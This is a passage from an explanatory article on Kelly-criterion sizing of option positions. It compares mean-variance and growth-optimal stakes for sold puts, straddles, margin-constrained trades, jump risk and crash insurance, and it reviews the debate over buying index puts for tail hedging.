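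Jeon, Kan and Li (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio With Options*, warn that the mean-variance formula for several assets can recommend uncovered option sales that leave the investor with negative wealth. They therefore require final wealth to be at least zero. In their model, this constraint reduces the investor's expected utility most when implied volatility exceeds actual volatility, which is when selling options looks most attractive. Under the constraint, the most risk-averse investor in their tests on S&P 500 options holds more of the index and sells a small number of out-of-the-money calls against it, much like a covered call. A Kelly bettor needs a stricter rule, because this constraint still allows wealth to fall to exactly zero.

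### Puts that behave like the share

The usual formula works better for a cash-covered put that is deep in the money, meaning that the strike price is far above the current share price. The buyer of such a put will almost certainly exercise it, so the seller will almost certainly end up buying the share. With a share price of 100, a strike price of 150 and a premium of 50, the seller's profit at expiry is

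50 − (150 − S) = S − 100

for any final share price S up to 150. This is the profit from buying the share at 100. The seller also sets aside 100 of their own money for each put, the same as the cost of the share. The returns are no more lopsided than the share's own, apart from the cap on gains above 150.

The next table compares this put with an out-of-the-money put that pays 10 if the share ends at 80, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. It uses the six share prices from the earlier call example, which range from 80 to 140.

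| Put sold | Premium | Worst loss per unit of premium | Mean-variance formula | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike price 150 | 50 | 0.4 | 49% | 52% |
| Strike price 90 | 2 | 4 | 22.2% | 12.5% |

The usual formula gives a slightly too small position for the deep in-the-money put. For the out-of-the-money put, it gives nearly twice the Kelly fraction, and growth at that size is minus 3.9 per cent per round, compared with plus 3.7 per cent at the Kelly fraction.

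### Buying and selling the same straddle

A straddle combines a put and a call with the same strike price and expiry, so it pays more the further the share price moves in either direction. Sinclair simulated 10,000 price paths for a share with a volatility of 50 per cent and no expected return, and plotted the profits from buying and selling a one-year straddle struck at the starting share price. The buyer's profits have a long tail of large gains, which are losses for the seller. He concludes that traders are right to size the two sides differently even when the expected value is the same.

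Implied volatility in the simulation was also 50 per cent, so the straddle was fairly priced and neither side had an edge. The Kelly fraction was therefore zero for both. The simulation shows how differently the two sides' profits are distributed, but their Kelly stakes would differ only if each side had some edge.

If the share starts at 100, the fair premium is 39.5. The buyer's returns have a skewness of about +3 and the seller's about −3. Suppose the buyer pays 35.9 and the seller receives 43.9, which gives each an edge of 10 per cent. In the last row of the table, the seller also pays 0.86 for a call with a strike price of 300, to limit the loss.

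| Position | Edge | Mean-variance formula | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought straddle | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Sold straddle | 10% | 15% | 0 |
| Sold straddle with a bought call at 300 | 9% | 15% | 12% |

The mean-variance formula gives the seller a larger stake than the buyer. With a 15 per cent stake, the seller would go bankrupt if the share price rose to about 4.4 times its starting level, which happens in about 7 of 10,000 paths. Buying the extra call as protection costs only 2 per cent of the premium received, but it raises the seller's Kelly fraction from zero to 12 per cent. Even then, the seller should stake about a fifth less than the formula gives, while the buyer should stake about a third more.

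A seller who relied on simulated paths alone would get a positive fraction even without the extra call, because any finite set of paths has a largest loss. The recommended fraction would then depend partly on the number of paths simulated. With 10,000 paths, the highest final share price is typically about six times the starting price, and the ruin bound is about 10 per cent. With a million, the highest price is nearly ten times the starting price, and the bound is about 5 per cent.

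### Margin calls

All these calculations assume the seller can hold the position until expiry, but if it loses money, the broker may demand a larger deposit, called margin. LYNX's *OCC Risk Disclosure Statement And Acknowledgements* warns that if a customer does not pay the extra margin, the broker may close positions "with little or no prior notice".

A regulatory notice on Justia (2023) gives the options exchange Cboe's deposit formula for sold options on a broad share index. The seller must deposit the option's current market value plus 15 per cent of the index value, minus any amount by which the option is out of the money, subject to a minimum. When the index falls, a sold put's market value rises, and any out-of-the-money deduction shrinks or disappears.

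Suppose an index stands at 100 and a trader with wealth of 20 sells one put with a strike price of 100 for a premium of 4. The account holds 24 in cash, and the required margin is 4 + 15 = 19. The index then falls to 80, and the put trades at 21 because it still has time to run. The required margin is now 21 + 12 = 33, so the trader is 9 short. If the trader cannot add that amount, the broker buys back the put for 21 and leaves the trader with 3, a loss of 85 per cent. If the index recovers to 100 by expiry, a trader who was able to hold the position would keep the premium and make 20 per cent.

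To avoid a forced sale, the trader's wealth must cover both the loss so far and the margin required above the option's market value. With v for that market value and m for the additional margin, the fraction must satisfy

f ≤ c/(v − c + m).

In the example this is 4/(17 + 12), or 13.8 per cent. If 80 were the lowest possible index level and margin did not matter, the ruin bound at expiry would be 4/16, or 25 per cent. Margin therefore nearly halves the largest stake that the trader can be sure of holding to expiry. Exceeding the lower limit does not by itself mean ruin, but it turns a temporary loss into a permanent one. The X in the first-order condition must then include the result of a forced sale, which a large stake makes more likely. If the price jumps before the broker can act, the loss may also exceed what the margin was meant to cover.

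The rules set minimum requirements, and brokers can ask for more. FINRA's *Interpretations of Rule 4210* tells firms to consider requiring higher minimum balances for accounts with uncovered options. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-10* (2026) adds a check during the trading day. It took effect on 4 June 2026, but brokers have until 20 October 2027 to phase it in. When a customer makes trades that use up margin, such as selling options, the broker must calculate the largest shortfall that follows any of those trades that day and have the customer cover it as promptly as possible. The broker may instead block trades that would cause a shortfall. Customers who repeatedly fail to pay can lose the right to open new short positions for up to 90 days.

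Holding more cash reduces the danger. In the example, a trader with 96 of wealth for each put has 100 after receiving the premium, enough to buy the index at the strike price. The stake is then only 4.2 per cent of wealth, and under the Cboe formula the margin requirement would approach the trader's cash only if the index became nearly worthless.

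## Does frequent rebalancing remove the effect of skewness?

Frequent rebalancing turns one large, lopsided bet into many small ones. If prices move without jumps, skewness stops mattering and the mean-variance formula becomes exact, even for an option. If prices can jump, part of the skewness remains however often the trader rebalances.

### An option as a leveraged share

An option's elasticity is the percentage change in its price when the share price rises by 1 per cent. Write P for the share price, C for the call price and Δ for the change in the call price per dollar of change in the share price. The elasticity is then

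Ω = ΔP/C.

Over a very short interval, two other things affect the call's price. It loses value as expiry approaches, and it gains from the curvature of its price, which makes it rise by more when the share goes up than it falls when the share goes down. If the market prices the call at the volatility the investor expects, these two effects cancel (with an interest rate of zero). The call's return is then Ω times the share's return, so its edge is Ωμ and its variance is Ω²σ². The mean-variance formula gives

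f = Ωμ/(Ω²σ²) = (μ/σ²)/Ω,

which is the share's Kelly fraction divided by the option's elasticity.

In *Optimal control of option portfolios and applications* (1999), Korn and Trautmann derive this formula and prove that the investor ends with the same wealth as one who trades the share. A fairly priced option therefore adds no growth. Korn and Trautmann plot the result for a share with an expected return of 5 per cent a year and a volatility of 25 per cent, whose Kelly fraction is 0.8. The table gives values for their one-year call with a strike price of 100.

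| Share price | Call price | Elasticity | Share of wealth in the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.27 | 7.8 | 10.2% |
| 100 | 9.95 | 5.5 | 14.5% |
| 120 | 23.71 | 4.1 | 19.7% |

The fraction changes with the share price and the time left, so the investor has to keep trading. Kraft (2003), in *Elasticity approach to portfolio optimization*, recommends first choosing the best elasticity for total wealth, then finding holdings that produce it.

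If the investor instead buys the call at a share price of 100 and holds it to expiry, the Kelly fraction is 11.0 per cent and growth is 1.5 per cent a year. Continuous adjustment raises growth to 2.0 per cent, the same as for the share, because it keeps the exposure to the share at 80 per cent of wealth. If an investor put 14.5 per cent of wealth into the call and left it alone, that exposure would grow to 117 per cent after the share price rose quickly to 120, and shrink to 29 per cent after it fell quickly to 80.

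For the share itself, rebalancing hardly matters. An investor who puts 80 per cent of wealth into the share and does not rebalance for a year also gets growth of almost exactly 2.0 per cent. *On Asymptotic Log-Optimal Buy-and-Hold Strategy* (2021) cites a similar result from earlier work, that continuous rebalancing is only slightly better than rebalancing at short intervals when there are no trading costs.

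The elasticity formula fails for options whose price can either rise or fall when the share price rises. Korn and Trautmann give the example of a butterfly spread, a combination of calls that pays most if the share ends near 100. Three months before expiry, its elasticity is zero at a share price of about 100.5. Near that price, the optimal position becomes enormous, and it switches from buying to selling as the share price crosses that level. They suggest leaving the position unchanged until the share price has moved away from it.

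The formula also fails for a trader whose edge comes from volatility. Suppose the trader correctly expects a volatility of σ but the market prices the call at a lower volatility, s. The gain from curvature then exceeds the loss from the passage of time by (σ² − s²)P²Γ/2 per unit of time, where Γ is the rate at which Δ changes with the share price. The trader could sell shares against the call to remove all other risk and keep this gain. The profit is riskless in a model with continuous trading, so the optimal stake has no upper limit.

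Real traders cannot copy or hedge an option this perfectly. Jeon and colleagues list jumps, changing volatility, gaps between trades, trading costs and limits on borrowing among the reasons.

### What happens to skewness over short intervals

For a two-outcome bet, the skewness correction to the mean-variance formula depends on the product of the Sharpe ratio and the skewness. Shorter rebalancing intervals lower the Sharpe ratio, because the edge is proportional to the length of the interval and the standard deviation is proportional to its square root.

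Suppose an investment has an edge of 5 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 15 per cent. The return comes in n equal steps a year, each with a 90 per cent chance of a small gain and a 10 per cent chance of a larger loss. The skewness of each step is −2.7 for any n, but the losses get smaller as n rises.

| Steps per year | Loss in a bad step | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.25 |
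| 12 | 12.6% | 1.78 |
| 252 | 2.8% | 2.11 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.22 |

The last figure is μ/σ². Lototsky and Pollok prove that the Kelly fraction approaches this value whatever the distribution of the steps, as long as no move can exceed a fixed number of standard deviations. They find the same limit in a model where the number of bets is random.

Jumps behave differently because a shorter interval makes them less likely but not smaller. If jumps of size J arrive at a rate of λ a year, they add about λhJ³ to the third central moment over an interval of h years. Skewness is the third central moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation. That cube is proportional to h^1.5, so the skewness is proportional to 1/√h. The Sharpe ratio is proportional to √h, so the product of the skewness and the Sharpe ratio approaches a constant as h shrinks.

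The next table compares two shares, each with an expected return of 7 per cent a year. The first moves smoothly with a volatility of 15 per cent. The second has the same smooth movements but also drops by 20 per cent at random times, once every ten years on average.

| Interval | Skewness, no jumps | Sharpe ratio × skewness, no jumps | Skewness, with jumps | Sharpe ratio × skewness, with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
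| 1 year | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| 1 month | +0.13 | +0.017 | −0.50 | −0.062 |
| 1 day | +0.03 | +0.001 | −2.9 | −0.079 |

Over a year, compounding makes even the second share's return positively skewed, so annual figures can hide the jumps.

Skewness can also arise without jumps if volatility tends to rise when prices fall. *Variance Dynamics* (2015) separates this skewness, which at first grows with the square root of the horizon, from the skewness of individual price moves, which fades as 1/√N over N periods. Frequent rebalancing therefore removes the skewness caused by changing volatility if the trader adjusts the stake to the current volatility.

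Option prices can help distinguish smooth models from models with jumps. Implied volatility usually varies with the strike price, and the slope of this relationship is called the skew. *Short-time asymptotics for the implied volatility skew under a stochastic volatility model* (2015) shows that as expiry approaches, the skew stays bounded if prices move continuously but follows a power law in the remaining time if they jump. Models with jumps could reproduce how the skew behaved in options with less than three months to expiry.

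### The Kelly fraction when prices jump

Lototsky and Pollok derive a growth rate that covers both kinds of movement. For jumps of random size J that arrive at a rate λ, it is

G(f) = fm − f²σ²/2 + λE[log(1 + fJ)],

where m is the drift between jumps and σ² is the variance of the smooth movements alone. The first two terms are the usual ones for continuous trading, and the third treats each jump as a separate bet that the investor cannot adjust partway through. Setting the slope to zero gives

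m − fσ² + λE[J/(1 + fJ)] = 0.

*Multi-Asset Utility Maximization with Jump Signals* (2026) has a similar formula for several assets, in which the jump term depends on the combined gain or loss across all holdings.

For the share that drops by 20 per cent every ten years, λ is 0.1 and m is 0.09, since the extra 2 per cent of drift makes up for the average loss from jumps. The condition is

0.09 − 0.0225f − 0.02/(1 − 0.2f) = 0,

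or 0.0045f² − 0.0405f + 0.07 = 0. The root below the ruin bound of 5 is 7/3, or 2.33.

*Dynamic Asset Allocation With Event Risk* (Liu, Longstaff and Pan, 2002) reaches the same figure by a different method. The last column of the next table gives its results for an investor with logarithmic utility. The expected return in excess of interest is always 7 per cent, and the volatility excluding jumps is 15 per cent. The mean-variance column shows that return divided by the total variance, including jumps.

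| Jump | Average time between jumps | Mean-variance formula | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| −20% | 10 years | 2.64 | 2.33 |
| +20% | 10 years | 2.64 | 2.79 |
| −90% | 100 years | 2.29 | 0.94 |
| +90% | 100 years | 2.29 | 2.82 |

Liu and colleagues call it surprising that even upward jumps reduce the optimal holding. They explain that, with the expected return fixed, the extra variance outweighs the benefit of positive skewness. The mean-variance column separates the two effects. Jumps of 20 per cent in either direction raise the variance, which lowers the fraction from 3.11 to 2.64. The shape of the distribution then lowers it further for downward jumps and raises it for upward ones.

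They also fit a model to US share returns from 1802 to 2000. The market fell by at least 20 per cent in eight separate months, with an average fall of 25 per cent. They therefore assume a 25 per cent drop every 25 years on average, which reduces the fraction for a logarithmic investor from 4.40 to 3.16. An investor who ignored this risk and held 4.40 times their wealth in shares would lose everything in the first such drop. With a 50 per cent drop every 100 years instead, the fraction is 1.86.

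### What a jump does to an option

Elasticity describes how an option responds to a small price change, but not to a jump. The next table shows three positions with the same exposure to small moves in Korn and Trautmann's share when it trades at 100. The options run for a year and have a strike price of 100. For simplicity, implied volatility stays at 25 per cent after the jump.

| Position | Size as a share of wealth | Share jumps to 50 | Share jumps to 80 | Share jumps to 120 |
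|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 80% | −40% | −16% | +16% |
| Bought calls | 14.5% | −14% | −11% | +20% |
| Sold puts | 17.7% | −71% | −22% | +11% |

The three positions would produce the same wealth if prices moved smoothly and the investor adjusted continuously. If prices can jump, the call buyer's returns are positively skewed and the put seller's are negatively skewed. Continuous adjustment cannot remove the difference because a jump's entire gain or loss occurs before anyone can trade. To find the correct stake, the investor has to recalculate the option's price after each possible jump and use the resulting returns in the jump term of the growth rate.

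### Returns with infinite variance

The earlier example of infinite variance had a finite edge. Lototsky and Pollok give one in which even the edge is infinite. A contract that costs 1 pays the square of a number drawn from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The contract loses money half the time, but its average payoff has no limit. The growth rate is

G(f) = 2 log(√f + √(1 − f)),

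which peaks at f = 1/2. The bettor should therefore stake only half their wealth, despite the infinite edge.

Vlasiuk studies returns that follow a Lévy-stable distribution. This family includes the normal distribution, whose tail index α is 2, and heavier-tailed distributions, whose α is lower. Vlasiuk assumes that, over some range of holding periods τ, α is between 1 and 2 and the typical size of returns grows as τ^(1/α). For longer holding periods, the variance is finite and the typical size grows as the square root of τ. Vlasiuk also assumes that the statistical properties of returns don't change over time and that returns far apart in time are almost independent.

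As with uncovered calls, the growth rate is minus infinity whenever losses can exceed the bettor's wealth. A buyer who does not borrow avoids this, since an asset's price cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. But many models use logarithmic returns, which have no lower limit, and putting these directly into log(1 + fX) gives a growth rate of minus infinity at any positive stake.

Vlasiuk therefore uses the value-at-risk cap described earlier. The variance in the usual formula is infinite, so he replaces it with an average of squared returns that leaves out the extremes. This average grows as τ^(2/α). If the edge is proportional to τ and small compared with the typical size of returns, the optimal fraction is proportional to

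τ/τ^(2/α) = τ^(1 − 2/α).

The optimal fraction does not depend on the holding period when α is 2, but it falls as the holding period lengthens when α is lower. In *Fat Tailed Kelly*, Schulist (2016) uses monthly returns up to 2015 to estimate an α of 1.87 for shares and 1.68 for bonds. If these values applied to all periods between a day and a month, the optimal fraction would be lower for a one-month holding period than for a one-day period, by about 19 per cent for shares and 44 per cent for bonds.

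This result depends on leaving out the worst returns, so it does not show that traders who rebalance more often can safely take larger positions. If the cap leaves out the worst 0.5 per cent of returns, it omits about one return every 17 years for a trader who rebalances monthly, but more than one a year for a trader who rebalances daily. Jumps do not get smaller as the interval shortens, so a daily trader with a larger position is more exposed to them.

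### Trading costs and closed markets

Continuous trading is impossible in practice, and *Rebalancing Frequency Considerations for Kelly-Optimal Stock Portfolios in a Control-Theoretic Framework* (2018) notes that costs may make high-frequency trading worse than trading less often.

Continuously adjusting a holding of Korn and Trautmann's call adds about 0.5 per cent of wealth a year. With the 5 per cent gap between buying and selling prices that Faias and Santa-Clara report, each trade costs around 2.5 per cent of its value, so trades worth 20 per cent of wealth in a year would cancel the gain. If the share price jumped from 100 to 120, the investor would have to sell calls worth about 11 per cent of their starting wealth. An investor who wants this exposure would usually do better to hold the share.

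Stock exchanges also close overnight and at weekends, and news in between can make the next opening price very different from the last close. For an option trader, such a gap has the same effect as a jump. If the share in the last example fell quickly but smoothly from 100 to 50, a put seller who adjusted continuously would lose about 43 per cent of their wealth. If the share instead closed at 100 and opened at 50, the seller would lose 71 per cent.

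Traders who adjust every day should therefore calculate the stake from returns that include the overnight gap. Those who cannot trade before expiry, or would find trading too expensive, should use the full distribution of returns at expiry.

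## How does the answer change when options are held with other assets?

Whether a holding raises a portfolio's growth rate depends on what it pays when the other holdings do badly. An option with a negative edge can therefore raise the growth rate, while an asset with a positive edge may add nothing to it.

### Betting on every outcome

The simplest case is a market in which an investor can bet separately on every possible outcome. For each outcome i, there is a contract that costs mᵢ and pays 1 if i occurs and nothing otherwise. If the interest rate is zero, the prices add up to 1, because holding one of each contract always pays 1. The prices can therefore be treated as the market's probabilities. Let bᵢ be the investor's own probability of outcome i, and Wᵢ the investor's final wealth if i occurs, starting from wealth of 1.

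A little extra money spent on outcome i buys 1/mᵢ contracts per unit, and each of these raises the expected logarithm of wealth by bᵢ/Wᵢ. At the optimum, moving money from one contract to another cannot help, so bᵢ/(mᵢWᵢ) must be the same for every outcome. The bᵢ add up to 1, and so do the costs mᵢWᵢ, since together they use up the starting wealth. The common value is therefore 1, which gives

Wᵢ = bᵢ/mᵢ.

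The best payoff in each outcome is the investor's probability divided by the market's. The money spent on outcome i is mᵢWᵢ, which is simply bᵢ. As Kelly put it, the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets", although the odds still determine what those bets pay. The growth rate is

G = Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ/mᵢ).

This quantity is the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart they are. It is zero if the investor agrees with the market on every probability and positive otherwise.

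Suppose a share trading at 100 can end at 90, 100 or 110, and the investor thinks a move in either direction is more likely than market prices imply.

| Final share price | Market's probability | Investor's probability | Best final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 110 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

A straddle with a strike price of 100 costs 5 here and pays 10 if the share moves, so it either doubles the stake or loses it. An investor who puts 20 per cent of wealth into the straddle and keeps the rest in cash ends with the wealth shown in the table, which grows by 2.0 per cent per round. Spending 30, 40 and 30 per cent of wealth on the three separate contracts gives the same result. Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, shows that a bettor always has many equally good sets of bets when the bookmaker takes no profit margin.

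Wealth can grow much faster when the investor can bet on each outcome separately. The buyer of the six-price call in the earlier example gets growth of 1.3 per cent per round from the call alone. Growth would be 2.3 per cent if a separate contract on each of the six share prices traded at the market probabilities in that example. Most of the difference comes from the share price of 140, to which the buyer gives a probability of 0.05 and the market 0.02. The growth-maximising payoff at that price is 2.5 times wealth, but the call provides only 1.7 times.

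### Reading a payoff as a set of beliefs

Soklakov (2010), in *Learning, investments and derivatives*, rearranges the rule to read b = payoff × m and compares it with Bayes' theorem. Under that theorem, an outcome's probability after research is its earlier probability times a factor proportional to the likelihood, which is the chance of getting those research results if that outcome were going to occur. An investor who starts from the market's probabilities and updates them should therefore hold a payoff proportional to the likelihood. In the straddle example, the payoffs are in the ratio 3 to 2, so the investor's research results must have been 1.5 times as likely if the share was about to move as they were if it was about to stay put. If the research is uninformative, the payoff should be the same as cash.

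We can also start from a position and work out the beliefs that would justify it. A person with all their wealth in a call has nothing if the share ends below the strike price, so their implied probability of that is zero. Soklakov argues that the implied beliefs about large price rises are just as unreasonable, because a call's payoff has no upper limit, whereas research with a finite number of possible results cannot raise the probability of any outcome by more than a certain factor. He concludes that people who buy a call to hold it behave like growth-maximising investors with "views so extreme that no research could be found to back them up".

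This objection is too harsh on a buyer who stakes only part of their wealth. With 9.9 per cent of wealth in the six-price call, the implied probability of each share price is the market's probability multiplied by final wealth. The probability of a share price of 80 falls from 0.10 to 0.09, and that of 140 rises from 0.02 to 0.034, which are modest disagreements with the market. The objection still applies to very high share prices, where even a small holding of calls would eventually make up most of the buyer's wealth.

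Seemingly mild opinions can produce the same problem. Suppose the market's distribution for a share is lognormal with a volatility of 20 per cent, and an investor agrees about the centre but expects a volatility of 25 per cent. The growth-optimal payoff is 0.8 times wealth if the share stays at the centre, 1.6 times if it rises by 49 per cent or falls by 33 per cent, and 14 times if it rises by 123 per cent or falls by 55 per cent. Few investors who think the market's volatility estimate is too low have any evidence about moves of that size. Soklakov recommends a payoff that returns to the cash level outside the range the research covers.

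*Deriving Derivatives* (Soklakov, 2013) describes straddles and strangles (a put and a call with different strike prices) as crude approximations to this U-shaped payoff. The straddle in the three-price example matches that payoff exactly only because the example has so few outcomes.

### The price at which an option is worth adding

Most investors cannot bet on every outcome separately, so they have to ask whether a particular option improves what they already hold. Suppose they hold cash and the Kelly fraction s of a stock with net return R, which makes final wealth W = 1 + sR. An option costs c and pays Y. A small amount of money moved from cash into the option changes the growth rate at the rate

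E[(Y/c − 1)/W].

The first-order condition for the stock is E[R/W] = 0. Since 1 = W − sR, it follows that E[1/W] = 1, and the slope above is positive if

E[Y/W] > c.

The investor should buy some of the option if its price is below this weighted payoff, and sell some if its price is above it. The weight 1/W is large in outcomes that leave the investor poor. Writing the average of a product as the product of the averages plus the covariance gives

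E[Y/W] = E[Y] + cov(Y, 1/W),

so an option is worth more than its expected payoff to someone whose other holdings lose money when it pays.

Aurell, Baviera and colleagues, in *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives*, turn this condition into a theory of option prices. An option's price would rise if growth-maximising investors all wanted to buy it and fall if they all wanted to sell, so the market is in balance when their best holding of the option is zero, which happens at c = E[Y/W]. Dividing each outcome's probability by W gives new probabilities that add up to 1 and under which the stock has no edge. Of all the sets of probabilities that remove the stock's edge, this one is the closest to the original in relative entropy.

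If a share can only move to two prices, the new probabilities don't depend on the investor's beliefs, and the theory agrees with standard option pricing. A fairly priced option then adds no growth, as in the continuous-trading model described earlier. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) proves this for puts at any strike price. With three or more possible prices, an option can provide a payoff that the share can't.

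Aurell and colleagues tested their prices on calls on the Swedish OMX index with up to ten working days to expiry, using data from January to September 1995. A line fitted to market prices against theoretical ones had a slope of 1.003. The test could not distinguish their theory from Black–Scholes because the two gave practically the same prices. It also relied on an estimated Kelly fraction of 14 times wealth, with a standard error of 8.6.

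They also show that prices depend on what else investors can hold. If someone spreads their money over many independent stocks, no single stock has much effect on their wealth. The weight 1/W is then close to 1 in every outcome, and an option on one of those stocks is worth close to its expected payoff.

An asset with a positive edge can fail the same test. The buyer of the six-price call expects the share to gain 2 per cent on average and would put 105 per cent of wealth into it if the call did not exist. After putting 9.9 per cent of wealth into the call, the buyer benefits very little from adding the share, because it rises when the call has already made the buyer richer and falls when the premium is lost. The weighted average of the share's returns is then almost zero.

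### Crash insurance with a negative edge

Suppose a stock gains 25 per cent with probability 0.6, loses 10 per cent with probability 0.3 and loses 60 per cent with probability 0.1. Its expected return is 6 per cent. An investor who can hold only the stock and cash maximizes long-run growth by putting 64 per cent of wealth into the stock, which gives growth of 2.1 per cent per round. If the stock then falls 60 per cent, the investor is left with 61.7 per cent of the starting wealth.

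An insurance contract pays 1 in a crash and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.10. The weighted payoff is 0.10/0.617, or 0.162. The investor should therefore buy some insurance at any price below 0.162, although a buyer at that price would lose 38 per cent of the premium on average. The table gives the best combination of stock and insurance at several prices.

| Price per unit paid | Edge for the buyer | Share of wealth in stock | Share of wealth in insurance | Wealth after a crash | Growth per round |
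|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 218% | 14.5% | 1.00 | 6.6% |
| 0.12 | −17% | 172% | 11.8% | 0.83 | 4.2% |
| 0.14 | −29% | 124% | 7.5% | 0.71 | 2.7% |
| 0.162 | −38% | 64% | 0 | 0.62 | 2.1% |
| 0.18 | −44% | 7% | −8.9% (sold) | 0.56 | 2.5% |

The probability-ratio rule gives these figures directly. With three outcomes, an investor who can trade stock, insurance and cash can arrange any pattern of final wealth. At an insurance price of 0.12, the market's probabilities must be 0.457, 0.423 and 0.12 for the stock to be fairly priced. Dividing the investor's probabilities by the market's gives final wealth of 1.31, 0.71 and 0.83.

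Most of the extra growth comes from the larger stock holding that the insurance makes possible. If the investor kept 64 per cent in the stock and only added insurance at 0.12, the best amount of insurance would be 3.2 per cent of wealth and growth would be 2.6 per cent. Borrowing to raise the stock holding to 172 per cent produces the other three-quarters of the improvement. Limiting the worst loss raises the optimal stake here, as a free floor under the payoff does, even though this protection is expensive.

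With the larger position, the investor loses 29 per cent of wealth when the stock falls 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent before. This fall happens in three rounds out of ten. In a crash, the loss on the stock alone is 103 per cent of wealth, so the investor would be bankrupt if the insurer failed to pay or a lender closed the position before the payment arrived.

At a price of 0.18, the same investor does best by selling insurance and holding hardly any stock, because selling insurance then pays better than stock for bearing the risk of a crash. So a fairly small difference in price can determine whether buying or selling insurance is optimal under the condition.

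Kelly noticed that a bettor facing a bookmaker's margin may want some bets with a negative expected gain. Suppose a bettor gives three horses winning probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and contracts that pay 1 if the horse wins are priced at 0.40, 0.31 and 0.33. Only the first contract has a positive edge. If the bettor backs that horse alone, the best stake is 16.7 per cent of wealth, and growth is 2.0 per cent. Putting 22.4 per cent on the first horse and 8.6 per cent on the second raises growth to 2.7 per cent, even though the second bet has an edge of −3 per cent.

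Whelan finds in simulations that such hedging bets would be common and that they make the whole strategy more aggressive. The hedged strategy therefore loses more if the bettor's probabilities are wrong and the bookmaker's odds, apart from the margin, are right. In the three-horse example, wealth would then shrink by 4.2 per cent per round, compared with 2.6 per cent for the single bet.

### Are real index puts cheap enough?

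Out-of-the-money puts on a share index are the closest thing in real markets to the crash insurance in the example. Investors have long argued, sometimes rudely, about whether these puts are cheap enough. According to Advisor Perspectives' *empirical support for tail risk strategies* (2020), the argument reached Twitter after the crash of early 2020, with Nassim Taleb and Cliff Asness on opposite sides. Taleb is an adviser to Universa Investments, a hedge fund firm that sells crash protection, and Asness is at AQR, an investment firm that sells alternatives to it.

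Universa's founder argues for buying crash insurance in *Those Wonderful Tenbaggers* (Spitznagel, 2017). He imagines insurance that makes ten times its cost in a year when the S&P 500 falls by at least 15 per cent and loses everything in other years, a payoff chosen so that it breaks even on average. A portfolio of 97 per cent shares and 3 per cent insurance would have grown faster than shares alone over the previous 10, 20 and 100 years. It would still have matched the index in all three periods if the insurance had made only about eight times its cost in a crash, an average loss of about 20 per cent a year. Over the 10 years to 2016, the portfolio would have matched the index even if the insurance had lost about 30 per cent a year on average.

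These thresholds follow from the growth calculation. Suppose a crash comes in one year out of eleven and takes 30 per cent off the index. For a very small holding of insurance, paid for by selling shares, the break-even average return is −30 per cent, because each unit of money is worth 1/0.7 times as much to the investor after a crash. A 3 per cent holding offsets part of the crash loss, so the last units of insurance add less. To break even, the insurance must then earn a profit of 8.0 times its cost in a crash, for an average return of −18 per cent. Spitznagel's result is therefore arithmetically sound and doesn't depend on an odd choice of dates.

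The paper doesn't settle the dispute, because its payoffs are invented and it contains no actual put prices. Spitznagel warns that his margin for error would probably be too small for an inexperienced investor trying to copy the payoff. Universa's record is impressive but hard to interpret. It made 4,144 per cent in the first quarter of 2020, and *How to trade like the investor who made $1bn in a day*, an article on Risk.net, reports that Spitznagel would not explain how. A gain of that size pays for 41 complete losses of the stake, which would take about ten years if the investor had to replace the stake every quarter, but less than four if it had to be replaced every month.

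Dubach's *Long Volatility Premium* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a portfolio with 3.3 per cent in Universa and the rest in the S&P 500 returned 12.3 per cent a year over the ten years to February 2018, more than the index. That period began just before the worst of the 2008 crash, so it favours crash insurance such as Universa's.

AQR's main objection to buying puts is that investors can reduce risk more cheaply by holding fewer shares. *Pathetic Protection* compares put buying with a mix of shares and cash, using simulations and an index of a strategy that buys puts 5 per cent out of the money. Puts reduced a portfolio's largest falls effectively only when they carried no extra premium and the market's fall coincided with the option's life. At the usual prices of index options, puts could make those falls worse for a given expected return.

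Villalon's *Rebuffed* illustrates the timing problem with an example. An investor buys a new put each month with a strike price 5 per cent below the market. The market falls 4 per cent in each of two consecutive months. The investor has lost nearly 8 per cent, plus two premiums, and neither put has paid anything.

Villalon also studied 99 funds that use options, all of which returned less than the S&P 500 from January 2020 to January 2025. He compared each fund with a mix of the index and Treasury bills that had the same average exposure to the market. Only 14 per cent of the funds returned more than their mix, and 81 per cent had a larger maximum loss than their mix did. This is direct evidence of lower growth, but it is a weak test of crash insurance because many of the funds sell calls for income or give up gains to pay for protection, and the returns are after managers' fees.

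Another AQR paper, *Tail Risk Hedging* (2020), favors trend following, a strategy that buys assets whose prices have been rising and sells those whose prices have been falling. According to Dubach's summary of AQR's research, puts did better in sudden crashes and trend following did better in long declines. For a Kelly investor who can adjust every month, sudden crashes are more dangerous than long declines because they act like the jumps discussed earlier.

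The two camps measure different things, and the weighted-payoff condition helps to connect them. Let X be the put's net return and μ and σ² the mean and variance of the index return R. Using the straight-line approximation 1 − sR for the weight 1/W, and the mean-variance fraction s = μ/σ², gives

E[X/W] ≈ E[X] − (μ/σ²) × cov(X, R) = E[X] − βμ,

where β is the put's covariance with the index divided by the variance of the index. (The approximation drops the product of the two average returns, which is small.) Economists call the right-hand side alpha, the average return left over after allowing for exposure to the market. A put has a negative β, so it can lose money on average and still have a positive alpha. To a first approximation, then, a Kelly investor who already holds the index should buy puts if their alpha is positive and sell them if it is negative.

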